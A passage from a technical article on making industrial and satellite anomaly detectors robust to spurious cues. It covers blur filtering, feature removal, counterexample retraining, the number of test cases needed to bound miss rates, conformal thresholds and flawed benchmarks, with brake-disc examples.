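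$$\sigma^2 + \sigma_j^2$$

per pixel to the squared distance. Suppose the two variances are equal at first, and averaging blocks of 16 pixels then cuts the new image's variance to a sixteenth. The stored images keep their old noise, so the total falls from $2\sigma^2$ to about $1.06\sigma^2$. Scores therefore drop for sound and defective parts alike, as in the camera example.

To repair the detectors, the researchers added a blur over 11 by 11 pixels before training and kept it in place afterwards. These are the F1 scores:

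| Category | D2Neighbors: old resizing | New resizing | New, with blur | PatchCore: old resizing | New resizing | New, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Capsule | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Pill | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Toothbrush | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Wood | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
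| Average | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Almost three quarters of PatchCore's decline came from toothbrushes. The researchers suggest that antialiasing weakened the thin, bent bristles that make a toothbrush defective, so PatchCore's features no longer captured them. If so, antialiasing removed evidence of a real defect rather than an irrelevant cue.

The new resizing method therefore changed both the noise in the background and the sharpness of the defect. If someone has marked the defects, a team can test the two changes separately by combining the old and new versions of each image. One combination uses the new pixels only outside the mark, and the other uses them only inside. If the detector misses more defects when only the background changes, it was relying on the background. Making the same combinations with images of defect-free parts would show whether the seams between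 old and new pixels raise the score.

The study also found that PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images and their captions, represented chest X-rays as similar largely because of text printed on them. A COVID-19 classifier built on this network had a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6% but wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from the more varied of its two data sources.

### How the distance measure changes the result

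The researchers also tried three ways of measuring the distance between an image and a stored example:

$$\sum_i |x_i - x_{ji}|^p, \quad p = 1, 2 \text{ or } 4$$

These are the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_4$ versions, and $\ell_2$ is the usual D2Neighbors. A larger $p$ gives more weight to a few large differences and less to many small ones. Suppose a defect changes 100 pixel values by 1 while noise changes 50,000 values by 0.05. The middle columns show what each would add to the distance, and the last two give the measured F1 scores:

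| Version | From the defect | From noise | Defect's share | F1, old resizing | F1, new resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 100 | 2,500 | 4% | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| $\ell_2$ | 100 | 125 | 44% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| $\ell_4$ | 100 | 0.3 | 99.7% | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The $\ell_1$ version had the highest F1 score with the old resizing but declined the most when the resizing changed, so a developer who chose a detector by its benchmark result would have picked the most fragile one. Its F1 on capsules fell from 0.91 to 0.45 because the rough surface under the capsules had produced fine noise all over the image.

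The $\ell_4$ version only partly solves the problem. Its F1 on toothbrushes fell from 0.90 to 0.75, a bigger drop than for $\ell_2$. This is probably because smoothing shrinks the large differences that a thin bristle causes, and halving a difference divides its fourth power by 16. The $\ell_4$ version would also give little weight to a faint stain spread over a wide area, because it downweights small differences whether or not they are noise.

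### Limits of the experiment

The researchers kept only the five categories, out of 15, on which D2Neighbors had an F1 score of about 0.9 or more. That choice suits a study of detectors that seem to work, but it provides no evidence about the other ten categories. They also simulated only one change, using software on existing photographs, whereas a new camera would change the colour, sharpness and noise together.

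The study gives miss rates only for the unrepaired $\ell_2$ detector. An average F1 of 0.93 is compatible with any average miss rate from 0 to about 13%, depending on the number of false alarms. The brake disc factory, which can tolerate a miss rate of 1%, could not tell from this score whether the repair was good enough.

The results also do not show how much of the recovery came from removing noise itself. Blurring makes the two kinds of resized image much more alike, so the images in use match the training images again. Retraining the detector on antialiased images without blur might have achieved some of the same improvement, but the published results do not include this comparison.

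### Filtering the input

Blurring takes little compute and works with any image detector. It can also raise accuracy under the original conditions. With the old resizing, PatchCore's F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.97. On the new images, the figures in the study's supplement show an improvement for every detector and category except PatchCore on wood, which fell from 0.96 to 0.95, although the supplement reports an improvement in every case.

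The danger is that the filter also removes small faults. Take a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels (the study gives only the 11-by-11 size). It affects different patterns by different amounts:

| Pattern | Share of squared difference that remains |
|---|---|
| Independent noise | 2% |
| A single odd pixel | 2% |
| A long line one pixel wide | 14% |
| Regular marks 20 pixels apart | 67% |

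The blur helps if noise is mainly what hides a hairline crack, because it weakens noise seven times as much as the crack, but it makes the problem worse if machining marks hide the crack, because the marks keep nearly five times as much of their strength as the crack does. The team therefore has to measure the miss rate on the thinnest cracks the detector must find, at several blur strengths.

Shrinking the image may do more harm than the filter. If a disc 300 mm wide fills an image 224 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.3 mm. A crack 0.1 mm wide then spans less than a tenth of a pixel, and antialiasing reduces its contrast to less than a tenth of the original. In that case the factory needs higher resolution or separate photographs of each part of the disc.

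### Removing features

A filter cannot easily remove a supplier's stamp, because the stamp contains many frequencies. If the stamp always appears in the same place and no fault can occur there, the team can mask that area. Otherwise, the team can try to remove the network's internal features that respond to the stamp.

Kauffmann and colleagues did this for CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on images and their captions. A classifier built on CLIP recognised kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every test image. Removing the five or ten feature maps (the separate output channels of a layer) that responded most to text restored the accuracy to 85.0%. Removing twenty reduced it to 81.2% with or without the logo, so the extra maps had also carried useful information.

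A cue may instead be spread over many feature maps. Delzer and Bender describe a method for classifiers, P-ClArC, that removes a direction in the network's feature space. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 associated with the cue, and $z$ is the average of the features of images without it, the method replaces an image's features $a$ with

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top(a - z)$$

Every image then has the same amount of the cue. For an anomaly detector, a team could estimate $v$ by photographing the same discs under two lamps and averaging the difference in features.

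This works only if faults change the features in directions other than $v$. A crack that shifts them at 45 degrees to $v$ loses half of its squared distance, and one that shifts them along $v$ can no longer be detected.

### Combining detectors

Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) average the rescaled scores of KDE, an autoencoder and a deep one-class detector, which they call "bagging". The idea is that the detectors have different weaknesses, so each can make up for the others. The combined detector's heatmaps covered more kinds of feature and overlapped more often with the real defects.

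The deep detector alone had a higher AUROC than the combination, probably because the other two detectors were weaker and supplied two thirds of the combined score. Averaged over the paper's 15 categories, the AUROC was 88% for the deep detector and about 63% for each of the other two. On carpets, those two did worse than chance.

The researchers describe the average as working like a logical "or", which flags an input if any detector scores it as unusual. The average works this way only when one score is very high. For example, if the threshold is 3 and the three scores are 6, 0 and 0, the average is 2 and there is no alarm. Using the highest score would produce an alarm, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each detector has a false alarm rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is almost 3%.

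The paper predicts that the combination will generalise better, but its experiments did not include a change of conditions. If all three detectors depend on the same camera noise, a better camera lowers all their scores. Before relying on a combination, a team should apply the single-factor test to each detector and to the combined score, and check whether the detectors miss the same faults.

### Adding varied normal data

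If the detector flags sound discs whenever the lamp dims, one repair is to add photographs of sound discs taken under dim lamps. This should help detectors that compare an input with its closest stored examples, but it will do little for a KDE detector with a wide bandwidth, which in effect compares every image with the average one.

More varied training images can also cause the detector to miss faults. Once PatchCore's memory includes dark patches from dimly lit discs, a dark crack on a brightly lit disc may closely match one of them. The team could reduce this risk by correcting the brightness of each image first, or by keeping a separate memory for each lamp setting.

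Adding variation unrelated to the cue may have no effect. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested this on classifiers by adding random variations from a generative model. Accuracy rose on two of five datasets, by 4 and 12 percentage points, and stayed the same on the other three.

### Retraining with counterexamples

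The main method in that paper looks for a classifier's mistakes by generating counterfactual images, which are altered to change its prediction. A "teacher", either a person or a trusted model, then decides whether the correct label has changed too. If a bolder watermark changes the prediction to "smiling" but the person in the photograph still isn't smiling, the method adds the altered image to the training data with the label "not smiling". Retraining on such images makes the watermark a less useful cue.

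Bender and colleagues checked whether the teacher's answers mattered by replacing them with random ones. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement did not come just from having more images. The generator's quality also mattered. On tissue images where the colour cast of a hospital's equipment was the cue, their preferred generator raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three others left it unchanged or lowered it.

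Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others in 2026, in a reproducibility study that also covers only classifiers. They used nine versions of five image datasets. In eight versions, each combination of class and cue that broke the usual pattern had only eight training images and two validation images. The measure is average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for the four combinations of class and cue. The changes below are in percentage points:

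| Repair | What it does | Average change | Range | Best on | Worst group declined on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on balanced data | +4.2 | −1.2 to +10.2 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with many errors | +6.6 | +0.3 to +17.3 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction | +10.6 | +0.9 to +27.5 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
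| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | +14.3 | −0.3 to +28.5 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Counterexamples | Adds altered images with correct labels | +19.4 | 0 to +43.4 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Counterexamples worked best overall, but on one version of the tissue images, accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find out why, because judging the altered images requires expertise in pathology.

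The other four methods had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave them labels showing which images contained the cue. When the labels came from SpRAy, the method that groups similar heatmaps, they were good enough to use on only five of the nine versions. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC made one medical classifier worse than before the repair.

Agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it looks because Delzer and Bender also co-wrote the 2025 paper, and the results for counterexamples are identical to the decimal on all five datasets the papers share, which suggests that they come from the same experiments. The results for deep feature reweighting differ, with 71.9% on one set of tissue images in the 2025 paper and 63.2% in the 2026 paper. An independent group still needs to confirm the ranking.

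None of this shows how well counterexamples would repair an unsupervised detector. A team could generate altered photographs of sound discs that the detector wrongly flags, have an inspector confirm that the discs still look sound, and add the photographs to the normal data. It is more dangerous for the detector to accept a cracked disc once the noise is gone. A photograph of that disc cannot be added to the normal data, so using it would require a detector that can also learn from labelled anomalies, such as FCDD.

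### Testing the repaired detector

A repair changes the anomaly scores, so the old threshold no longer applies. The team should set a new one using normal images that it did not use in the repair, then measure the false alarm rate and the miss rate for every type of fault and operating condition. It should also repeat the faithfulness tests, the audit and the single-factor tests, including those that the original detector passed, because a detector that no longer responds to noise may have become more sensitive to lighting.

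These tests need fresh data because the images that exposed the problem also guided the choice of repair. Suppose a team tries ten repairs that all have a true miss rate of 5%, and tests each on the same 50 cracked discs. If their errors are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one repair misses nothing. The team would choose that one and might believe it had solved the problem. Similarly, Delzer and Bender's use of two validation images per rare group sometimes led them to select a repair that did worse on the test data than others they had tried.

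The factory should therefore set aside some cracked and sound discs before anyone starts looking for wrong reasons, and use them to test the detector only after the repair is final. If the detector fails on them and the team changes it again, those discs have become development data, and the next version needs a new set.

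## Testing on known failure cases

After the last repair, the team has to measure how often the detector misses real faults, most directly by running it on known failure cases. These cases must be new to the detector and numerous enough to verify the required miss rate. Each also needs a harmless control, because an alarm on a faulty part does not prove that the fault caused the alarm.

### Where the cases come from

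| Source | What a team can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | Whether the detector flags faults that really happened | How it handles faults that nobody noticed |
| Seeded physical defects | Whether a known defect on a real part, seen by the real camera, raises an alarm | Whether natural defects look the same |
| Injected sensor faults | How large a stuck or drifting reading must be to raise an alarm | How the rest of the machine would react |
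| Simulation | How the detector responds to faults too rare or dangerous to produce | The influence of anything the simulation leaves out |

For each recorded incident, the team should note how the fault was found. If the cases come from the detector's own past alarms, its miss rate on them will be zero whatever its real miss rate is. Customer returns and faults caught by a different kind of test are much better evidence.

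Engineers inject a sensor fault by altering a recording from a healthy machine, for instance by adding five degrees to one temperature, so they know exactly when the fault began. But in a working plant, the control system would react to the false reading and open or close valves, which would change other readings too. The altered recording lacks those changes, so the injected fault may be easier or harder to detect than a real one.

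Simulated defects need to be checked against real ones. *ISP-AD*, a dataset of screen-printed surfaces, includes both synthetic defects and real ones from the factory floor. A team with both kinds can compare how often the detector misses simulated and real defects of similar size. If it misses 1% of simulated cracks but 20% of real ones, the simulated cracks cannot replace real ones in testing.

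The mix of defect sizes also matters, because large, obvious defects lower the average miss rate. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) tested a recent detector that compares each image with a reconstruction of its normal features. The detector's average AUROC on MVTec AD was 99.7%, but it missed 36% of the 250 images with the smallest defects when the threshold was two standard deviations above the average score for normal images. The threshold was the same for all 15 product categories, which may have raised this figure. A team should therefore report the miss rate for each range of defect sizes.

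### Keeping the cases unseen

The test cases must not influence the training, the threshold or the choice of detector. This rule is easy to break when setting the threshold. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier detector, SuperAD, whose developers chose each product's threshold by maximising F1 on the labelled test images. SuperADD instead sets aside an eighth of the normal training images, takes the 95th percentile of the values in their anomaly maps, and multiplies it by a fixed factor to get the threshold. The factor came from experiments, so a team that copies this method should choose its factor without using the final test cases.

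All images of one physical part should stay in the same data split. If some photographs of a cracked disc are used to set the threshold and others are in the test, the test partly measures how well the detector handles a crack that already influenced the threshold.

The team should also hold back whole types of failure. Muhamath (2026) shows why in *ShiftSplit-AD*, which adds a filter to a detector that compares image patches with stored normal patches. The filter is meant to remove the effects of changed imaging conditions. Muhamath chose its settings from experiments on bottles, including their test labels. With those settings, the filter raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.99 on bottles with added noise, but lowered the average AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 on four other products with the same noise.

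For brake discs, the team could tune the detector with rim cracks and missing holes, and keep surface pores and cracks between the holes for the final test. If there are only a few defect types, the team can hold out each one in turn, redoing all the tuning without it before testing on it.

Testing a detector on fault types that were held back gives only a rough estimate of how well it will catch unfamiliar faults, because the number of types limits the estimate's precision. For example, if the detector reliably catches all eight held-back types, and those eight were a random sample of the possible types, it could still miss up to 31% of types, at 95% confidence. In practice the sample is not random, because engineers can hold back only the types they know.

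### How many cases it takes

Suppose the detector's true miss rate is $p$ and the team tests $n$ independent cases. The detector catches each one with probability $1-p$, so the probability of no misses at all is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a miss rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, the team needs enough cases that such a bad detector would pass at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

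For $p = 0.01$ this gives $2.996/0.01005 = 298.1$, so the team needs 299 cases. For small $p$, the answer is close to $3/p$.

If the team is willing to accept one miss, a bad detector has more ways to pass, so the condition becomes

$$(1-p)^n + n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

The second term is the probability of exactly one miss. These are the smallest numbers that satisfy each condition:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
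|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If the detector misses one of 299 cases, its observed miss rate is only 0.33%, but the upper limit on its true miss rate is about 1.6%, up from 1% with no misses, so it fails a 1% requirement.

The team has to choose its rule before the test. Suppose it plans for 299 cases and, after one miss, extends the test to 473. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

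A detector that meets the requirement can still fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. Even at 0.1%, it fails about one time in four. A team that expects its detector to be only slightly better than required should plan a larger test that allows several misses.

These numbers apply to each type of fault separately, so five types at 1% each require 1,495 cases. At about 100 cracked discs a year, the brake disc factory would need three years to collect 299 natural cracks of all types combined, so it will have to rely partly on seeded cracks.

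### Why 299 images of one crack are not 299 cases

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the outcomes are independent. If a detector catches a crack in one photograph, it will probably catch the same crack in the next. A team that tests 299 photographs of one crack has tested one case, and a single success rules out only miss rates above 95%.

Most real test sets lie between these extremes. Take 30 cracked discs with 10 photographs each. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent cases is

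$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of photographs per disc and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same disc. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 photographs are worth about 55 cases. However, a test without misses gives no information about $\rho$, so the safest choice is to count discs. Thirty discs without a miss put the upper limit at 9.5%, compared with 1% if the team wrongly counts photographs.

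Repeated scenes are common in public datasets too. In the public test set of MVTec AD 2, a newer benchmark discussed below, each category has 15 defective images per lighting condition, and Liang and Osorio Rivera point out that the same scenes recur across conditions. The drinks cans category has 90 defective images across six conditions, but only about 15 scenes. A perfect result would therefore put the upper limit at 18%, rather than the 3.3% that 90 independent cases would give.

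Cracks in discs from one faulty batch may also be similar because they share a cause, such as a badly cooled mould. The team should record the batch, machine and date of each case, and choose cases from as many different batches, machines and dates as possible.

### What conformal p-values guarantee

A conformal p-value measures how extreme a new anomaly score is compared with the scores of $n$ normal inputs that the developers did not use for training:

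$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If 4 of 99 normal images score at least as high as a new image, the new image's p-value is $5/100 = 0.05$. The detector raises an alarm when $p(x) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate the team will accept.

A normal input is guaranteed to trigger an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. With 99 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.01$, the detector raises an alarm only if the new image scores higher than all of them. If the new image is also normal, each of the 100 images is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability of an alarm is at most 1 in 100. *ConfHit (2026)* explains that this guarantee requires the score to be trained without the calibration data, and the calibration and new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. The guarantee does not require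 any assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

A p-value computed from $n$ normal images is at least $1/(n+1)$. The brake disc factory would need a false alarm rate of 0.01% for half of its alarms to be real, so the team needs at least 9,999 normal images.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With the highest of 99 normal scores as the threshold, the false alarm rate averages 1%, but there is a 14% chance that this particular threshold has a rate above 2%, which would persist until the factory recalibrated. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee that holds for the particular data a team has, and a confidence limit on the false alarm rate at every threshold. If the threshold is simply the highest normal score, the earlier formula is enough. With 299 independent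 normal scores, the team can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 1%.

The guarantee on false alarms does not limit the miss rate. A detector that ignores its input and outputs random numbers satisfies the guarantee with a false alarm rate of 1%, but it misses 99% of faults. Only testing on real or realistic faults can distinguish it from a detector that works.

The false-alarm guarantee also fails when conditions change, because the new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Muhamath set a threshold that flagged 5% of clean, defect-free bottles. When noise was added, the unfiltered detector flagged 100% of them.

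A smaller change can have a similar effect over time. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) retrained satellite detectors every month and fitted a curve to the highest scores to set a threshold that 1% of normal scores should exceed. They say this 1% is a target, not a guaranteed false alarm rate. Their true negative rates imply false alarm rates of 2.3% on one mission and 19.9% on the other, although merging alarms less than six hours apart may explain part of the excess.

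### Guarantees for unfamiliar categories

A different approach, called PAC ("probably approximately correct"), does give a guarantee about misses, within a stated margin and with a stated probability. The team needs a clean sample of normal inputs and an unlabelled sample in which some share $\alpha$ (not the $\alpha$ above) belongs to unfamiliar categories.

For any threshold $t$, let $F_0(t)$ be the share of clean inputs that score at or below it, and $F_m(t)$ the same share for the unlabelled mixture. The mixture contains $1-\alpha$ normal inputs and $\alpha$ unfamiliar ones, so the miss rate for the unfamiliar inputs is

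$$F_a(t) = \frac{F_m(t) - (1-\alpha)F_0(t)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose 5% of the mixture is unfamiliar, and 98% of clean inputs and 93.5% of the mixture score below the threshold. The team can then estimate the miss rate as $(0.935 - 0.95 \times 0.98)/0.05$, or 8%, without labelling any unfamiliar inputs. They can lower the threshold until this estimate is small enough.

Dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies sampling error, so the method needs very large samples. If sampling error changes the 93.5% by half a percentage point, the estimated miss rate changes by 10 points. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees (2018)* reports tests in which 1% of inputs were unfamiliar. With samples of 10,000, the basic version of the method caught 91% of the unfamiliar inputs on average, with a false alarm rate of 3%, although the theory required about 11.6 million examples. With samples of only 100, it caught 72%.

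If 1 disc in 10,000 were cracked, any error in the measured shares would be 10,000 times as large in the estimated miss rate. The approach is more realistic where unfamiliar inputs are common, such as new species in a wildlife survey.

It also assumes that the clean sample contains only normal inputs and that the team knows $\alpha$ or an upper limit for it. The normal inputs in both samples must come from the same distribution. If someone changes the lamp between the two samples, the calculation can count brighter normal discs as unfamiliar. Future unfamiliar inputs must also resemble those already in the mixture, so the guarantee does not cover new kinds of fault that appear later.

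### How benchmarks mislead

Developers often support a detector with published benchmark results, but these can be unreliable. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular collections of recordings from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and others. They found that most of the individual recordings had at least one of four flaws, and concluded that much of the apparent progress in the field may be an illusion. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, list the four:

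- **Triviality.** The anomalies are so obvious that a very simple rule finds them.
- **Unrealistic density.** Anomalies fill far more of the recording than they would in real use.
- **Mislabelling.** Some labelled anomalies look exactly like normal data, or the reverse.
- **Run-to-failure bias.** Recordings tend to end with the failure, so a detector can score well by flagging the last part of each one.

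The survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes a dataset with unrealistic anomaly density, where a single anomaly accounts for about 65% of the anomalous time steps. A detector that catches this one anomaly gets most of the available score.

The scoring can be just as misleading. A convention called point adjustment counts every time step of an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. Suppose each anomaly lasts 300 time steps, anomalies make up 5% of the recording, and a detector flags 1% of all time steps at random. It flags each anomaly at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or 95%. Its F1 score is about 0.02 without point adjustment and 0.89 with it. *PaAno (2026)* drops point adjustment for this reason and uses TSB-AD, a benchmark that corrects some of the labelling errors in older data.

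Counting each anomaly as one event is reasonable, because an operator may need only one alarm. But the evaluator must then count false alarms in a way that penalises flagging everything. The European Space Agency (ESA) benchmark does this by multiplying event precision by the share of normal time points that the detector leaves unflagged.

Benchmarks also usually supply perfectly clean training data, which factories rarely have. Chen and colleagues (2026) added anomalous images to the training data of MVTec LOCO, a benchmark that includes missing and misplaced parts, and ordinary detectors got worse. Anomalies in the calibration data can also make the threshold too high. Suppose 10 of 1,000 supposedly normal calibration images contain cracks and have the highest scores. If the threshold is set so that 1% of the images exceed it, it will fall just below the scores of those ten, and any crack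 that scores lower will pass. Before setting a threshold, the team should have an inspector check the highest-scoring "normal" images and remove any that show a defect.

### Harder industrial images

Detectors had almost solved the original MVTec AD, so some of the same researchers built a harder successor. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 8,000 high-resolution images of eight products, including transparent vials, overlapping walnuts and shiny cans. Some defects are extremely small. One hidden test set uses the same lighting as the training images, and another shows the same scenes under varied lighting.

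The defect annotations for these two sets are not public. In a 2025 competition, each account could submit results only twice a week, which limited how far entrants could tune their detectors to the test (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025, *From Benchmarks to Reality*). A company can do the same by giving its hidden cases to a separate group and limiting the number of attempts.

The competition used F1 scores calculated over pixels, which show how well the flagged area matches the marked defects. These are the average scores in per cent:

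| Detector | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 |
| ISVL, the 2025 winner | 53.8 | 51.4 |
| SuperADD, from May 2026 | 57.4 | 54.4 |

The newer detectors' average scores drop little when the lighting changes, but their scores differ widely between products. SuperADD scored 88.5 on fabric and 11.6 on cans, and its score for cans fell to 0.4 under mixed lighting. Roming and colleagues report that it often failed to detect very thin scratches and missing parts. A factory that inspects shiny metal for hairline cracks should give more weight to the score for cans than to the average.

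A detector can lose little under changed lighting and still perform poorly. PatchCore lost only 8% of its score, but that score was already very low under regular lighting. The threshold seems to explain much of this poor result. On AU-PRO, which measures how well a detector locates defects across many thresholds, PatchCore scored 41.9 under regular lighting, slightly above EfficientAD's 40.0 at the same image size. Its anomaly maps apparently contained useful information that the fixed threshold discarded.

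These scores are for pixels, so they do not show what share of defective parts a detector would miss. For whole images, Liang and Osorio Rivera found that INP-Former's AUROC fell from 99.7% on the old benchmark to 63.4% on the public test set of the new one. On wall plugs, it was 46%, no better than guessing. The result comes from one training run, but the fall is far too large for variation between runs to explain. Several of the best competition entries were also built on INP-Former, with added steps such as processing high-resolution images in tiles.

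When computed separately for each lighting condition, INP-Former's AUROC was 4 points lower on underexposed images and about 1 point higher on overexposed ones. These differences are uncertain because each product had only 4 to 12 normal images per condition. A factory would also need one threshold that works for all conditions, which cannot be tested by computing AUROC within each condition.

### Satellite telemetry

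The ESA benchmark uses real recordings from two satellite missions. It includes problems that a cleaned-up benchmark would leave out, such as gaps, irregular timing and anomalies in the training data. Mission 1 covers 14 years and has 118 anomalies, and Mission 2 covers 3.5 years and has 31. These numbers are still small for safety purposes. If the anomalies were independent and a detector caught all 118 in Mission 1, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 2.5%. If it caught all 31 in Mission 2, the limit would be 9.2%.

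Engineers also labelled rare nominal events, which are unusual but planned or expected changes, such as a manoeuvre that they commanded. Mission 1 has 78 of these and Mission 2 has 613. The main results count both kinds of event as things to detect. These are the event results when the detectors received all the channels:

| Detector | Mission 1 precision | Mission 1 recall | Mission 2 precision | Mission 2 recall |
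|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | below 0.001 | 0.967 | 0.022 | 0.903 |
| Five-standard-deviation rule | 0.002 | 0.761 | 0.203 | 0.972 |
| Telemanom-ESA-Pruned | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.058 | 0.964 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | 0.852 | 0.408 | 0.721 | 0.621 |

The first three rows are Kotowski and colleagues' original results. Telemanom is a neural network that forecasts the next readings and flags large errors. Isolation Forest missed only 3% of the events on Mission 1, but fewer than one in a thousand of its alarms were real.

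The last row is from September 2026. Alcarria and colleagues made alarms far more trustworthy, but their detectors missed 59% of events on Mission 1 and 38% on Mission 2. The detectors' reported score was still about 0.70 on both missions because the benchmark's main measure, $F_{0.5}$, gives precision more weight than recall. That weighting suits operators overwhelmed by false alarms, but it can rank detectors in the wrong order when a miss is the dangerous error.

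The last row is also not directly comparable with the others, because the detectors were trained on each month and tested on the next, while the original study trained on the first half of each mission. The researchers chose a different type of detector for each mission after statistically analyzing its whole recording, including the later months. They did not use labels to choose, but a team monitoring a new satellite could not choose this way because it would not yet have the later data.

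Detectors that learn from labelled faults may do better than unsupervised ones, although the evidence is weak. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.63 for a supervised network on Mission 1, compared with 0.08 and 0.43 for ECOD, an unsupervised method. But the network's reported accuracy of 0.98 cannot come from the study's event formula, which would give about 0.56. The researchers may have scored the supervised networks by time point and the unsupervised methods by event, in which case the results are not comparable.

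On a small subset of Mission 2's channels, a version of Isolation Forest achieved an $F_{0.5}$ of 0.949. Most of the events there were rare nominal ones with large, sudden signal changes. When Kotowski and colleagues counted only anomalies, no detector could accurately identify the nine real ones among the harmless events. A detector can therefore get a high score by responding to any sudden change.

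### Pairing each case with a nuisance-only control

To find out whether a detector responds to the fault or merely to change, the team needs a control for each failure case. The control should have the same irrelevant differences from normal data but no fault. For a cracked disc that a customer returned, it would be a similarly worn disc without a crack. Ideally, the team tests all four combinations:

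| Input | Correct verdict | Detector that responds to cracks | Detector that responds to wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disc, no crack | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Worn disc, no crack | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| New disc, crack | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Worn disc, crack | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

Both detectors have a miss rate of zero when tested only on returned discs. Adding the worn disc without a crack identifies the detector that responds to wear, and the new disc with a crack shows that this detector would miss cracks in discs that aren't worn.

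Other kinds of case need different controls. For a simulated crack, the same software can paste an uncracked patch in the same place to check whether the detector is responding to the pasted edge. If one of two temperature sensors on a pipe drifts by five degrees, the control could be a recording in which both rise by five degrees because the machine is working harder. In the ESA data, resets that operators commanded are rare nominal events, so they can serve as controls for uncommanded resets, which are anomalies.

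To test image conditions, the team can alter photographs it already has. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, 2025) makes one or two random changes to each test image, such as blur, noise, shadows or a brightness between half and one and a half times the original. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) changes the background colour of objects and adds a border to images of textures, in both normal and defective images. Both need altering because if only the defective images had a border, a detector could identify them by it.

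*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision (2026)* replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures but left the objects and their defects in place. The performance of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed.

The noisy bottles show how a control changes what passing a test means. The unfiltered detector flagged every defect-free noisy bottle. If it also flagged every defective noisy bottle, a test on the defective ones alone would give a miss rate of zero, even though the alarms would contain no information about defects.

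If the detector flags both the fault and its control, the team should record the pair as unproven, not as a detection. Suppose the team tests 299 pairs and the detector flags every fault, but also flags 60 of the controls. The other 239 pairs support an upper limit of about 1.3% on the miss rate, and only for faults in similar conditions. The 60 false alarms count against the false alarm requirement, and the team can use them to identify which nuisance factor to investigate.

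Controls also have to cover changes that lower the score. A control without a fault would not have revealed the misses in the resizing experiment, so the team has to apply each nuisance change to the faulty part as well, in both directions, and check that the detector still flags it.

Making a detector less sensitive to nuisance factors can have a cost that an average hides. Muhamath tested the filter on photographs of aero-engine blades taken under changed lighting and viewpoints. These are the AUROCs for each type of damage:

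| Damage | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Fracture | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Groove | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Breakdown | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| All types | 0.68 | 0.73 |

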